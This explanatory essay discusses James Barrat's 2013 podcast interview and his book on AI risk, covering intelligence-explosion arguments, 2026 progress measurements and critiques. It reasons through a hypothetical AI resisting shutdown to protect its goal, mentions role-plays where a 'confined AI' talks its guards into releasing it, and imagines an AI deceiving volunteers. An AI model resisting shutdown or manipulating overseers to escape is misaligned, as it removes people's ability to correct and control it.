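# James Barrat's 2013 interview on Singularity 1 on 1 about "Our Final Invention"

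## The interview, the two speakers and the book

On 1 October 2013, Nikola Danaylov, the founder of the website Singularity Weblog, released a 70-minute episode of his podcast, *Singularity 1 on 1*, in which he interviewed the American documentary maker James Barrat. They discussed Barrat's book *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, which Thomas Dunne Books published the same day. Barrat wrote the book as a warning, because he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves within the century, saw no sign that anyone knew how to control such machines, and thought humanity might well not survive them.

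The podcast was named after the technological singularity, a predicted period when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee. Barrat preferred the term "intelligence explosion", according to 33rd Square's *James Barrat on Our Final Invention* (2013), a technology site's report of the interview. The statistician I. J. Good coined that term for the rapid series of improvements that would begin once a machine could design better machines.

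Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. No such machine existed in 2013. Chess programs could beat grandmasters but do nothing else. In *Our Final Invention*, his review of the book for Scientific American, the risk researcher Seth Baum called programs of that sort narrow AI. A superintelligence, which Barrat calls artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a machine far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), Barrat defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a variety of novel environments and to learn, so a machine could be intelligent by his definition without feeling anything.

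### The recording

Danaylov had read an advance copy of *Our Final Invention*. In his notes to the episode, *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (Danaylov, 2013), he called it by far the most thoroughly researched "anti-The Singularity is Near book" he had come across. *The Singularity Is Near* is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's hopeful account of the same future, and a serious book on the other side was an obvious reason for the host of a podcast about the singularity to invite its author. Danaylov wanted to hear about Barrat's "abrupt change of mind" and the fear that followed it.

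His list of topics opens with Barrat's film work and remark that writing was his first love, then moves to his loss of optimism and the book's thesis. It also includes Barrat's views that AI is more like ballistic missiles than video games and that true intelligence is an unpredictable "black box", a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand. The two men discussed how anyone can study AI before it exists, and whether machines would go from human-level to far superhuman intelligence in hours to weeks (a hard takeoff) or years to decades (a slow one). The list ends with the "positive bias" of the singularity community, humanity's chances of survival and what people should do.

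Danaylov's site offers the conversation as audio and video, without a transcript. The written accounts from that week, Danaylov's own notes and a report that 33rd Square ran on 2 October, give little detail. Much of the report repeats Danaylov's wording, so it is only partly independent. It adds some details missing from the notes, including two direct quotations from Barrat and his praise for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. These presumably come from the recording. Neither account mentions an objection from Danaylov. He may have raised several, but there is no basis for attributing any particular one to him.

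Barrat's reasoning is much better documented in the book and in his other interviews from around its release. These offer some guide to what he told Danaylov, because he tended to repeat himself. 33rd Square quotes him telling Danaylov that "we really need to develop a science for understanding" machines cleverer than people before they arrive. He used almost the same sentence in an interview about the book with Smithsonian magazine, *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*

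### The host and the guest

Danaylov had been podcasting for three years when he interviewed Barrat. His first guest, in June 2010, was the Australian writer James Harvey, and in *James Harvey*, Danaylov (2010) announced many more interviews "to spark the discussion about the singularity". He went by the name Socrates, and ArnoldIT's *Singularity 1on1* (2016) describes him as "a man with many questions and few answers of his own". Singularity Weblog's *Nikola Danaylov on the Future Grind Podcast* mentions that he had served in the Bulgarian armed forces before he started podcasting. A listener's review from March 2012, preserved on Chartable, describes a show about accelerating technology, "its potential benefits and perils", with some science fiction, film and music. Guests have included Kurzweil, Noam Chomsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge. Danaylov also discussed *Our Final Invention* with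 Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who was trying to build AGI.

Barrat had spent twenty years making television documentaries for National Geographic, the BBC, the Discovery Channel, the History Channel and American public television. Most of the titles in Danaylov's notes concern archaeology and exploration, including *Lost Treasures of Afghanistan*, *Herod's Lost Tomb* and *Extreme Cave Diving*. *The Gospel of Judas*, which he produced and directed, set ratings records for the National Geographic Channel in April 2006. He and Danaylov described his work as making complicated subjects simple to understand.

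He researched AI in the same way, by travelling to experts and asking them questions. He has never claimed to be a theorist. In a May 2026 radio interview, WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming*, he said that he had not originated most of the ideas in the book, and named the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro as people who had.

### How Barrat changed his mind

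In 2000 Barrat was making a programme for the cable channel TLC about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew. He interviewed three people about intelligent machines. Two of the three, Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were untroubled. Kurzweil told him there would be no "alien invasion of robots coming over the hill" (quoted in Science Book a Day, 2013), since people would have made the robots themselves. Brooks insisted that robots with AI would be allies.

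The third was Arthur C. Clarke, who had written the novel and worked on the screenplay with Stanley Kubrick. At his home in Sri Lanka, Clarke said that it was "just a matter of time before machines dominate mankind" and that intelligence would win out, but he did not explain how. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that Clarke expected a struggle that humanity would lose, and that this contradicted everything Barrat had thought about AI.

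According to Danaylov, the Clarke interview "transformed entirely" Barrat's views and made him write the book. Barrat has described a more gradual change. On the book's second page, he recalls having been "drunk with AI's potential" until scepticism "slunk into my mind and festered" (quoted in John, 2016, *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*).

In the account he gave WXXI in May 2026, Barrat changed his mind even more gradually. He said he had been reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and thinking of the internet as a sort of giant brain with its own intelligence, and around 2009 he started a book celebrating this. Then he kept running into trouble. One example was Clarke's warning. Another was that he noticed AI experts would lecture for 45 or 50 minutes, then add in the last five that the technology might create problems nobody could control, and might even destroy us. He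 calls this the "five minute problem", and it persuaded him that these dangers were the real subject.

The later account is probably nearer the truth, at least in outline, because Barrat would hardly have set out to write a celebration in 2009 if Clarke had entirely transformed his views in 2000. But the details are shaky. Clarke died in 2008, so Barrat cannot have first heard his warning after starting the book; he must have remembered it. Barrat also told WXXI that he had used the phrase "five minute problem" in *Our Final Invention*, but the second chapter is headed "The Two-Minute Problem", which is presumably the same complaint. Earlier in the same broadcast, he said that the danger had come to him "all at once", which is closer to Danaylov's version.

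Clarke's part in the story has also grown. Barrat's best-known line is that humans steer the future because they are the smartest creatures, not the fastest or strongest, and that anything smarter will steer it instead. In 2013 he gave the line to Science Book a Day as his own. In 2017 he told Mountain Beltway that Clarke had said "something like this", and in 2026 he credited Clarke with it outright. The idea may well have come from Clarke, though the wording looks like Barrat's own.

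### Kurzweil's optimism

Barrat's book responds to the view set out in *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil (2005) argued that technology advances at an accelerating pace because each advance supplies tools for the next, and that within a few decades it will let people overcome the limits of their biology. Barrat wrote in Smithsonian magazine that Kurzweil expects people to reprogram their cells to defeat disease and ageing, put tiny robots in their blood that deliver more oxygen than red cells do, raise their intelligence with brain implants, and eventually move their minds into something more durable than a brain.

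The merger is the important part for the question of danger. If people join with their machines step by step, the first superintelligence will be at least partly human, and there will be no separate species of machine to fear. This picture was not yet complete when the two men first met. Kurzweil's book at the time was *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and a review in Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* points out that the future it describes is strange but not incomprehensible.

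33rd Square reports that Barrat mostly shared Kurzweil's dates but disagreed with him about the result. Barrat also did not think that merging humans with machines would make superintelligence safe. He told Smithsonian magazine that people are not reliably safe as they are, and that nobody knows what happens to a person's ethics when their intelligence is boosted. Humans, unlike machines, also have a biological basis for aggression, so more intelligence might simply make them more dangerous. This is a fair reply to the claim that a superintelligence would be safe because it was partly human, but it leaves open whether a gradual merger involving many people would be safer than a machine that overtakes everyone at once.

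In his review, Baum grants that Kurzweil acknowledges the risks but finds the overall tone "dangerously optimistic". According to The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, Kurzweil wrote in a later book that if humanity fails to meet the challenges of these technologies, "our very survival is in question". The two men differ over how likely failure is and how much has to go right to avoid it.

### The book and its thesis

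*Our Final Invention* has sixteen chapters and is based largely on interviews with people who were building AI or worrying about it. A paperback followed in 2015. In July 2023, some eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Quercus published a new edition with a new preface. In his review, *The human era is ending*, the philosopher John Gray (2023) quotes a passage from the preface about abilities that nobody had planned. Barrat's examples include writing computer programs and poetry, and lying to get past a Captcha, the test websites use to keep machines out. He has since written a sequel, *The Intelligence Explosion*.

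Barrat argues that within this century scientists will build machines as intelligent as people and, soon afterwards, machines far more intelligent. He says these machines will seek resources and resist being switched off, whatever goals they start with, and will not care about people unless their makers find a way to build that in. He concludes that human extinction is likely unless people learn to understand and control such machines before building them.

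In *Our Final Invention*, Barrat writes that catastrophe is "not just possible, but likely" if people do not begin to prepare very carefully now. This is a very strong forecast, but it is conditional, which is easy to miss. John agrees that AI carries enormous risks, but he reads the book as a "rhetorical tract" by a man with an unshakeable belief that AI will destroy humanity. As evidence, John lists many of Barrat's asides, such as the remark that we might see machines think like us "if we make it that far". Gray had the opposite impression and called Barrat "rigorously empirical".

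John is right about the tone. On the second page of *Our Final Invention*, Barrat describes experts who never questioned AI's safety as "suffering from delusions", and he doesn't present their case in the book. But this shows only that he had made up his mind before he wrote that page. If he did set out in 2009 to celebrate AI, he changed his mind through his research and then argued for his new view in the book.

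Baum disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cites his work, and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. Despite these ties, he was "not so sure" that AI would turn out as transformative as Barrat expected. He thought the chance was large enough to deserve far more attention than it was getting, and much larger than the chance of a major asteroid impact.

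## How and how soon machines might surpass people

Barrat took the idea of a final invention from I. J. Good, who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War and later became a professor of statistics in Virginia. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human minds far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

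In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the book, Barrat calls this "a simple and elegant proof". It proves only that such a machine could design better machines than people can, since the definition says it beats everyone at every intellectual task, and designing machines is one of them. An explosion does not follow, because the next machine might be only slightly better, and each one might be harder to improve than the last. Good gave no reason in this passage to think that the improvements would keep coming or would come quickly.

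Good also needed a way to build the first intelligent machine. In 1960 IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned to recognise simple visual patterns, and he thought such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to one. Today's leading systems are neural networks, so he guessed well about the method, but less well about the date. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* quotes his forecast that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

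Good's machine starts far above human level, while Barrat's story starts with a machine that equals people. Good addressed the gap between the two in his reply to a joke by the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good said that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, a figure he seems to have guessed.

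In 1965, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention we need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him tend to leave out that condition, and Barrat noticed that they also omit the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." So Good believed at the time that humanity needed the machine to get through the Cold War and its other troubles, and he expected to learn how to control it by asking it. This safeguard is odd because people would have to trust advice from a machine they did not yet know how to control.

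Good later became much gloomier. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for about thirty years, gave Barrat a copy of an autobiographical note that Good had written in 1998, at 82, on receiving an award from the IEEE Computer Society. Nobody had read it out at the ceremony. Writing about himself in the third person, Good recalled his opening sentence and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that, because of international competition, people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he added that we are lemmings.

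Good still seems to have expected an intelligence explosion, though Pendleton remembered him as having changed his mind about it. He had given up hope that people would stay in charge of it. The note is playful and very short, and its only reason is competition between countries. It shows what Good came to fear but adds nothing to his argument about how machines would improve.

### Hard and slow takeoff

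Good did not say how long an explosion would take. The interview covered both hard and slow takeoffs, but Danaylov did not note which Barrat thought more likely. The speed matters a great deal because if a machine went from human level to far beyond it over a weekend, its makers would have almost no chance to notice and correct a fault, and nobody else could build a rival in time. If the change took twenty years, there would be many chances to correct faults, and probably many machines of similar ability controlled by different people.

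How far a machine could improve itself depends largely on how much each round of improvement adds. Suppose its first redesign of itself adds 10 units of ability. If each later gain is half the one before, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20, however many rounds follow. If each gain is 1.5 times the one before, ten rounds add about 1,133 units.

| Rounds completed | Total if each gain is half the last | Total if every gain is equal | Total if each gain is 1.5 times the last |
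|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 30 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 132 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 100 | 1,133 |

Good's premises are compatible with every column. Even if diminishing returns limit how capable a machine can become, that limit could be far above human ability. When each gain is a fixed fraction *r* of the last, the total approaches 10/(1 − *r*), which is 20 if *r* is 0.5 but 100 if *r* is 0.9.

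The calculation doesn't specify how long each round takes. If each takes a year, reaching 1,133 units takes a decade, which is a slow takeoff despite the explosive arithmetic. To fit ten rounds into a day, the machine would have to finish each one in under two and a half hours on average. In that time it would have to think of an improvement and, usually, run experiments to test it. Experiments need computing power, and a machine can't get more chips just by thinking harder. Training a leading model from scratch takes weeks or months. Some improvements need no new training run, so this doesn't rule out a very fast takeoff, but anyone who predicts one should explain how the machine would get around these delays.

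A speaker in a Gizmodo discussion of the singularity argued that although computing power has grown exponentially, most interesting algorithmic problems use up the extra power, so "nature is against" programs that try to improve themselves. This is a reason to expect diminishing returns from self-improvement, but not a conclusive one, because a program can often make do with a good approximate answer.

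Peter McCluskey, a stock market speculator who reviewed Barrat's book on his blog in February 2014, thought its weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent in hours. He pointed out that a large fraction of people who had worked on AGI considered this too improbable to deserve much attention, and that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. He asked why Barrat did not pay some attention to the more complicated case in which a machine takes years to become superhuman, and whether someone who puts the chance of the first AGI conquering the world at 1% should worry about it.

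Barrat does not appear to have answered him. He was still relying on exponential growth when he spoke to WXXI in May 2026. Once a machine was as intelligent as people, he said, its intelligence would double regularly, probably within days or months, and it would soon be a million times more intelligent than we are. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, which would take about three weeks at one a day or twenty months at one a month. Barrat gave no reason for either pace. He compared our position with that of his German shepherd, who knows when it is time to eat but mostly has no idea what Barrat is doing. The comparison is a fair reason to doubt that human intelligence is the highest possible, but it is not evidence of how fast a machine would surpass it.

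So McCluskey's objection stands, but Barrat could have dropped the claim about hours and kept most of his warning, because five years would also be too short if nobody had learned to control the machine by then.

### What people expected in 2011 and 2013

Barrat wanted to find out when specialists expected AGI, so he and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher trying to build it, surveyed attendees of AGI-11, a 2011 conference on the subject. According to Mills's *AGI-11 survey*, they emailed two questions after the event. One asked when AGI, "however I define it", would arrive: before 2030, in 2030–2049, in 2050–2099, after 2100 or never. The other asked whether it was true or false that AGI would be a net positive event for humankind. Sixty of the more than 200 people who had registered replied. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100, while about 85% thought it would be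 good for humanity.

The respondents were not typical AI researchers. People seldom travel to a conference on AGI if they think it is impossible or centuries away, and those with the strongest hopes for it may also have been the most likely to answer the email. "Nearly half" of sixty is fewer than thirty people, or under 15% of those registered, and nobody knows what those who didn't answer thought. The questions were also crude. Someone who put the odds of a good outcome at 60% had to tick "true", as did people with no doubts, and many respondents complained about the choice of answers.

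If Barrat counts the survey respondents' opinion as evidence that AGI is coming soon, he should also count their opinion that it will be beneficial. He could reply that people building something have a motive to think well of it, and he and Danaylov discussed "the positive bias in the singularity community." But the same people also had a motive to think that they would succeed within their own lifetimes.

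Four days after Barrat's episode, on 5 October 2013, Danaylov released a 29-minute interview with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who gave a very different opinion, under the title "The Singularity is Science Fiction!" Play Podcasts' episode list, *Singularity.FM*, shows that by the end of the month the physicist Frank Tipler had also appeared, under the title "The Laws of Physics Say The Singularity is Inevitable!" In 2013 nobody had a measurement that could have done much to settle the disagreement between Chomsky and Tipler.

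### Measuring progress in 2026

Researchers now measure AI progress, though people disagree about what the measurements mean. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

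Even people who work on these measurements have found the pace hard to judge. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the figure would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. A model soon reached about 12 hours, though that estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast was much too conservative and said so in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The forecast now looks rather good, although METR has since changed its tasks, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

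The trend is more certain than the individual figures. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The "units of ability" in the sum above and Barrat's "million times more intelligent" have the same weakness, because nobody has a scale on which equal steps are known to be equally hard.

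The models are also much better at some kinds of work than others. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for Good's argument because a machine that improves itself has to choose what to try next, and there is often no quick way to check that choice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the novelist Ramez Naam, another of Danaylov's guests, compared METR-based projections with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. For tasks done with 80% success, he calculated that the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

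Whether AI is already speeding up AI research bears more directly on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. METR spent three months inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, studying this question. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, summarise METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

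Doubling the speed of AI research is far from an intelligence explosion, but it is the first step in one. In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour has to make research more effective, and the research has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than it had seemed. The second is less certain, because extra labour is of little use if everyone is waiting for computers to run experiments. Research has already roughly doubled in speed without hitting that limit, which rules out the strictest versions of the objection, but the limit could still slow research later. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but is only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards. Good's argument left the same gap in 1965, though there is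 now some data on it.

Forecasts have nonetheless changed quickly. Lifland and his co-authors now all expect an AI researcher better than any human one to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects machines at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

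In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put the question on 27 November to Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly over whether AI running on a fixed stock of computers could keep improving itself long enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to be confident that it could.

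Even this fast scenario takes months. A machine might still go through its last few rounds in hours, even if progress up to human level is slow, but Kokotajlo and Erdil were not arguing about that. They agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge and that the world needed a plan in either case. The economics writer Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about an explosion of Good's kind, and he suspects that this is the wrong thing to discuss.

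### Barrat's record as a forecaster

Barrat's forecast that machines would overtake people this century now looks cautious. Even Erdil, the sceptic in Patel's debate, gives a median date sixty years before the century ends. According to WXXI's summary of its 2026 broadcast, Barrat warned in 2014 that AI could surpass human intelligence within a decade. If he did, he was too early, since he told the station that nobody had yet created AGI.

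He also told WXXI that he had got it "really wrong" when he expected the National Security Agency or another part of the government, rather than a private company, to create AGI first. He remembered the NSA having a secret budget of $50 billion, and most of the companies now in the race did not exist then. Still, he had not ignored private companies. McCluskey complained that Barrat's book insisted Google must have an AGI project, despite denials from Google's Peter Norvig, on no better evidence than that Google would have liked one. McCluskey was right that this evidence was thin, but Google had bought DeepMind by the time he published his review.

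## Why Barrat expected such machines to be dangerous

A machine could be far cleverer than people and do them no harm, so Barrat needed a further argument. He took most of it from Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that it is very hard to give a machine goals that suit people. Danaylov's list of topics mentions neither man, but it includes the book's thesis, which Barrat could hardly have explained without their ideas. In a clip from a 2013 book event, which WXXI replayed in 2026, Barrat briefly said that the machines would "develop their own drives like resource acquisition and self-protection".

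### The basic AI drives

Omohundro trained as a physicist and later designed programming languages and learning systems. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argues that a machine with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. He defines a drive as a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

He starts with a system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however its makers built it. Such a system could rewrite its own software, and it would have a strong reason to do so, because a better algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence. But a careless change might also alter its goal, and it would then work toward something else from then on. It would therefore study its own design before changing it, and state its goal precisely so that later versions kept to it.

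The next step comes from economics. In the transcript of his 2008 conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person would drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better by their own standards. An opponent could also win money from them, one bet after another. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids this kind of exploitation only if it acts as though it assigned every outcome a number for its desirability (a utility function) and always chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Omohundro expected that machines able to inspect themselves would remove their own inconsistencies and come closer to this ideal than people do.

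Such a machine would usually protect its utility function, because a future version with a different one would do less to achieve its present goal. It would also guard the part of itself that measures success and avoid being destroyed. It would acquire space, energy and matter, and use them efficiently. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that it might copy itself, so that losing one copy would matter less.

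His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Suppose it expects to win 100 games, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off before it plays any of them. On average it will win 90. If it can remove that danger by giving up 2 wins, it can expect 98, so it will resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive and it needn't feel fear.

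The calculation can easily favor leaving the switch alone. If the chance of a switch-off were 1%, the robot could expect 99 wins by doing nothing, but only 98 by giving up two games to resist. Its designers could also deduct points for resisting. If the penalty were more than 8 wins, resistance would be worth less than 90 wins, and the robot would leave the switch alone.

Omohundro accepts that the drive depends on the goal. In 2016, on the website of his think tank, Self-Aware Systems, he gave turning oneself off as an example of a "perverse" goal to which the argument does not apply. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goal of using as few resources as possible. Omohundro thought such goals irrelevant to most real systems, and he distrusted simple prohibitions. He told the conference that a machine that felt revulsion at changing its own code might build another machine to do it.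 The penalty in the chess example has the same weakness, because it must cover everything people would count as resistance, including things they haven't thought of. Omohundro wanted designers to give machines cooperative goals, and societies to back these up with laws and enforcement.

### What the mathematics proves

Barrat overstated the case when he told WXXI that Omohundro had "proved mathematically" that AI would covet resources and would not want to be turned off. Omohundro used a mathematical theorem, but it only requires an agent's preferences to be consistent. A machine that consistently preferred to be off would satisfy it.

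Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, agreed with Omohundro but called earlier arguments "purely philosophical" and tried to supply the mathematics. Their model divides the universe into regions. An agent acts in each region, where some actions use up resources and others produce them, and it aims for the final state it values most. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one region. If it can get more resources out of that region than it has to put in, and the gain lets it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every best plan involves taking resources from that region.

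They illustrate this with regions made of digits. The agent can burn a digit to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Say it starts with no energy and wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which holds four 0s. People live in region H, which also holds four digits, and the agent is indifferent to that region. It will burn everything in H and use the energy to turn all of A into 1s. If it left H alone, it would have to burn two of A's digits and could finish with only two 1s.

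In the model, the agent takes the resources in H even when they are abundant elsewhere, unless collecting them uses more resources than it yields. This conflicts with the view of Frank Tipler, the physicist whom Danaylov interviewed later that October, who has asserted that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. An agent that cares somewhat about H is hardly better for the people living there, because it rearranges the region to suit its own preferences, which are unlikely to match theirs.

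The proof is about an agent that always finds the best possible plan, which no actual machine can do. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely. Of the drives it covers, the proof therefore handles self-preservation, which is central to Barrat's story, least well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they have not shown that powerful AI is necessarily dangerous.

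They also answer writers who expected machines to become ethical because trade and cooperation help with almost any goal. Their agent trades only while trade gains it more than force would, so this reassurance has some value at first but fails once a machine is much stronger than humanity. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI unsure of winning a conflict is less likely to succeed and also has less reason to start one. For example, if the chess robot's owners would switch it off at once after a failed attempt at resistance, it would have to be about 92% sure of success for resisting to be better than doing nothing.

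A machine might therefore cooperate for years because it is weak, and its good behaviour would then be little evidence of what it would do once it was strong.

### Deep Blue and the spaceship

Barrat's book quotes Omohundro's remark that a clever enough chess robot might also want to build a spaceship. In an October 2013 New Yorker essay, the psychologist Gary Marcus called this a "glib presumption" and pointed out that chess machines such as IBM's Deep Blue hadn't shown "the slightest interest in acquiring resources".

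This was true, but it is weak evidence against Omohundro's argument. Deep Blue searched through chess positions and had no representation of its own plug or of money, so it could not have considered a plan involving them. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, reads Omohundro as describing existing kinds of AI. Omohundro encouraged that interpretation when he told the Memphis conference that his conclusions covered every system discussed there, but he added that they would apply once those systems became sufficiently powerful.

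Marcus thought that Barrat was right to ask what risks lay ahead, and that machines' goals might change as they grew smarter and began to reprogram themselves. This worry differs from Omohundro's, in which the machine keeps the same goal and finds new ways to pursue it.

### Intelligence without benevolence

A machine that cared about people could have all of Omohundro's drives and still be safe. Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of AI since about 2000, argued that a machine would not care about people unless its makers managed to build that in. Getting better at achieving a goal doesn't make the goal less harmful. Indifference, without any hatred, is enough to make a machine dangerous, because people use land and energy that it could put to other purposes. Yudkowsky also staged role-plays in which he took the part of a confined AI and persuaded some of the people guarding him to let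 him out.

His other argument is that human values are complicated, so anyone who tries to write them down will leave something out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a machine told to cure cancer, which might kidnap people to experiment on. Nobody who asked for a cure would want this, but they might not think to forbid it. If they did forbid kidnapping, the machine could look for volunteers and lie to them about the risks.

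Barrat believes that a conflict over resources would end in extinction, but his explanation of how is less convincing. When a WXXI listener asked about this in 2026, he suggested that an AI might take down the electrical grid, or build microscopic robots that turned all matter, including people, into material for computing. Another listener asked why a machine that resists being turned off would cut the power. Barrat answered that it would do so only after finding another source. His general point is that something much more intelligent than humans would find a way. This claim does not depend on either scenario, which also makes it very hard to check.

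Ben Goertzel, who later ran the AGI-11 survey with Barrat, had already attacked the whole line of thought in a 2010 essay, which IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, republished. Goertzel had once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He named its central belief the "Scary Idea": anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He could not find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together himself from four premises:

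- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift into having no respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once machines reach a certain level.
- A hard takeoff that starts from a machine without provable safety will probably end badly for people.

Goertzel found the first premise "reasonably plausible", though he thought broad intelligence might bring some fellow feeling with it. He doubted the other premises. Human values have changed throughout history and seemed fairly robust to him. He expected a hard takeoff, if one came at all, only after a gradual approach to human-level intelligence, and nobody could yet estimate how it would turn out.

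He could have pressed harder on the first premise, because developers don't pick minds at random. They train today's language models on human writing and then on human judgements of the models' answers, which must start the models much closer to human values than a random mind would be. His case for robustness is weaker. Values have changed over the centuries while people could object and adjust, which is little evidence of what would happen if a machine that people could not stop acted on a slightly wrong version of those values.

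Goertzel also complained that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing it is likely. The same complaint applies to Barrat, because he called catastrophe likely without putting a probability on any of the steps. Goertzel wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. He was more worried about nasty people using such systems than about the systems themselves.

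McCluskey raised a further doubt in his 2014 review. A machine might follow a narrow reading of its goal, or it might become intelligent enough to work out what its makers had meant and do that. He could imagine either, and complained that Barrat, like most people, had jumped to the answer that suited his attitude to the risk. A chess machine's goal could be to produce moves that lead to checkmate under the rules, and it might turn the planet into a computer to pursue that goal. Or its goal could be to win in the opinion of a human arbiter. That concept is hard to program, but software able to take over the world could presumably understand it.

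The usual reply is that a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist can understand his victims without sharing their goals. The makers would have to give the machine the goal of doing what they meant before it was intelligent enough to know what that was. McCluskey saw this difficulty and wanted the optimists to explain how they would overcome it. Language models have reduced this difficulty, since they understand most everyday instructions while still well short of superintelligence, but there is still the question of whether they act on what they understand.

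### The black box

According to the description on Play Podcasts, Barrat told Danaylov that true intelligence is an inherently unpredictable "black box". In the book, he applies the term to neural networks. Because nobody understands what happens inside one, he concludes that its output "can't ever be predicted" and that the network can never be verifiably safe.

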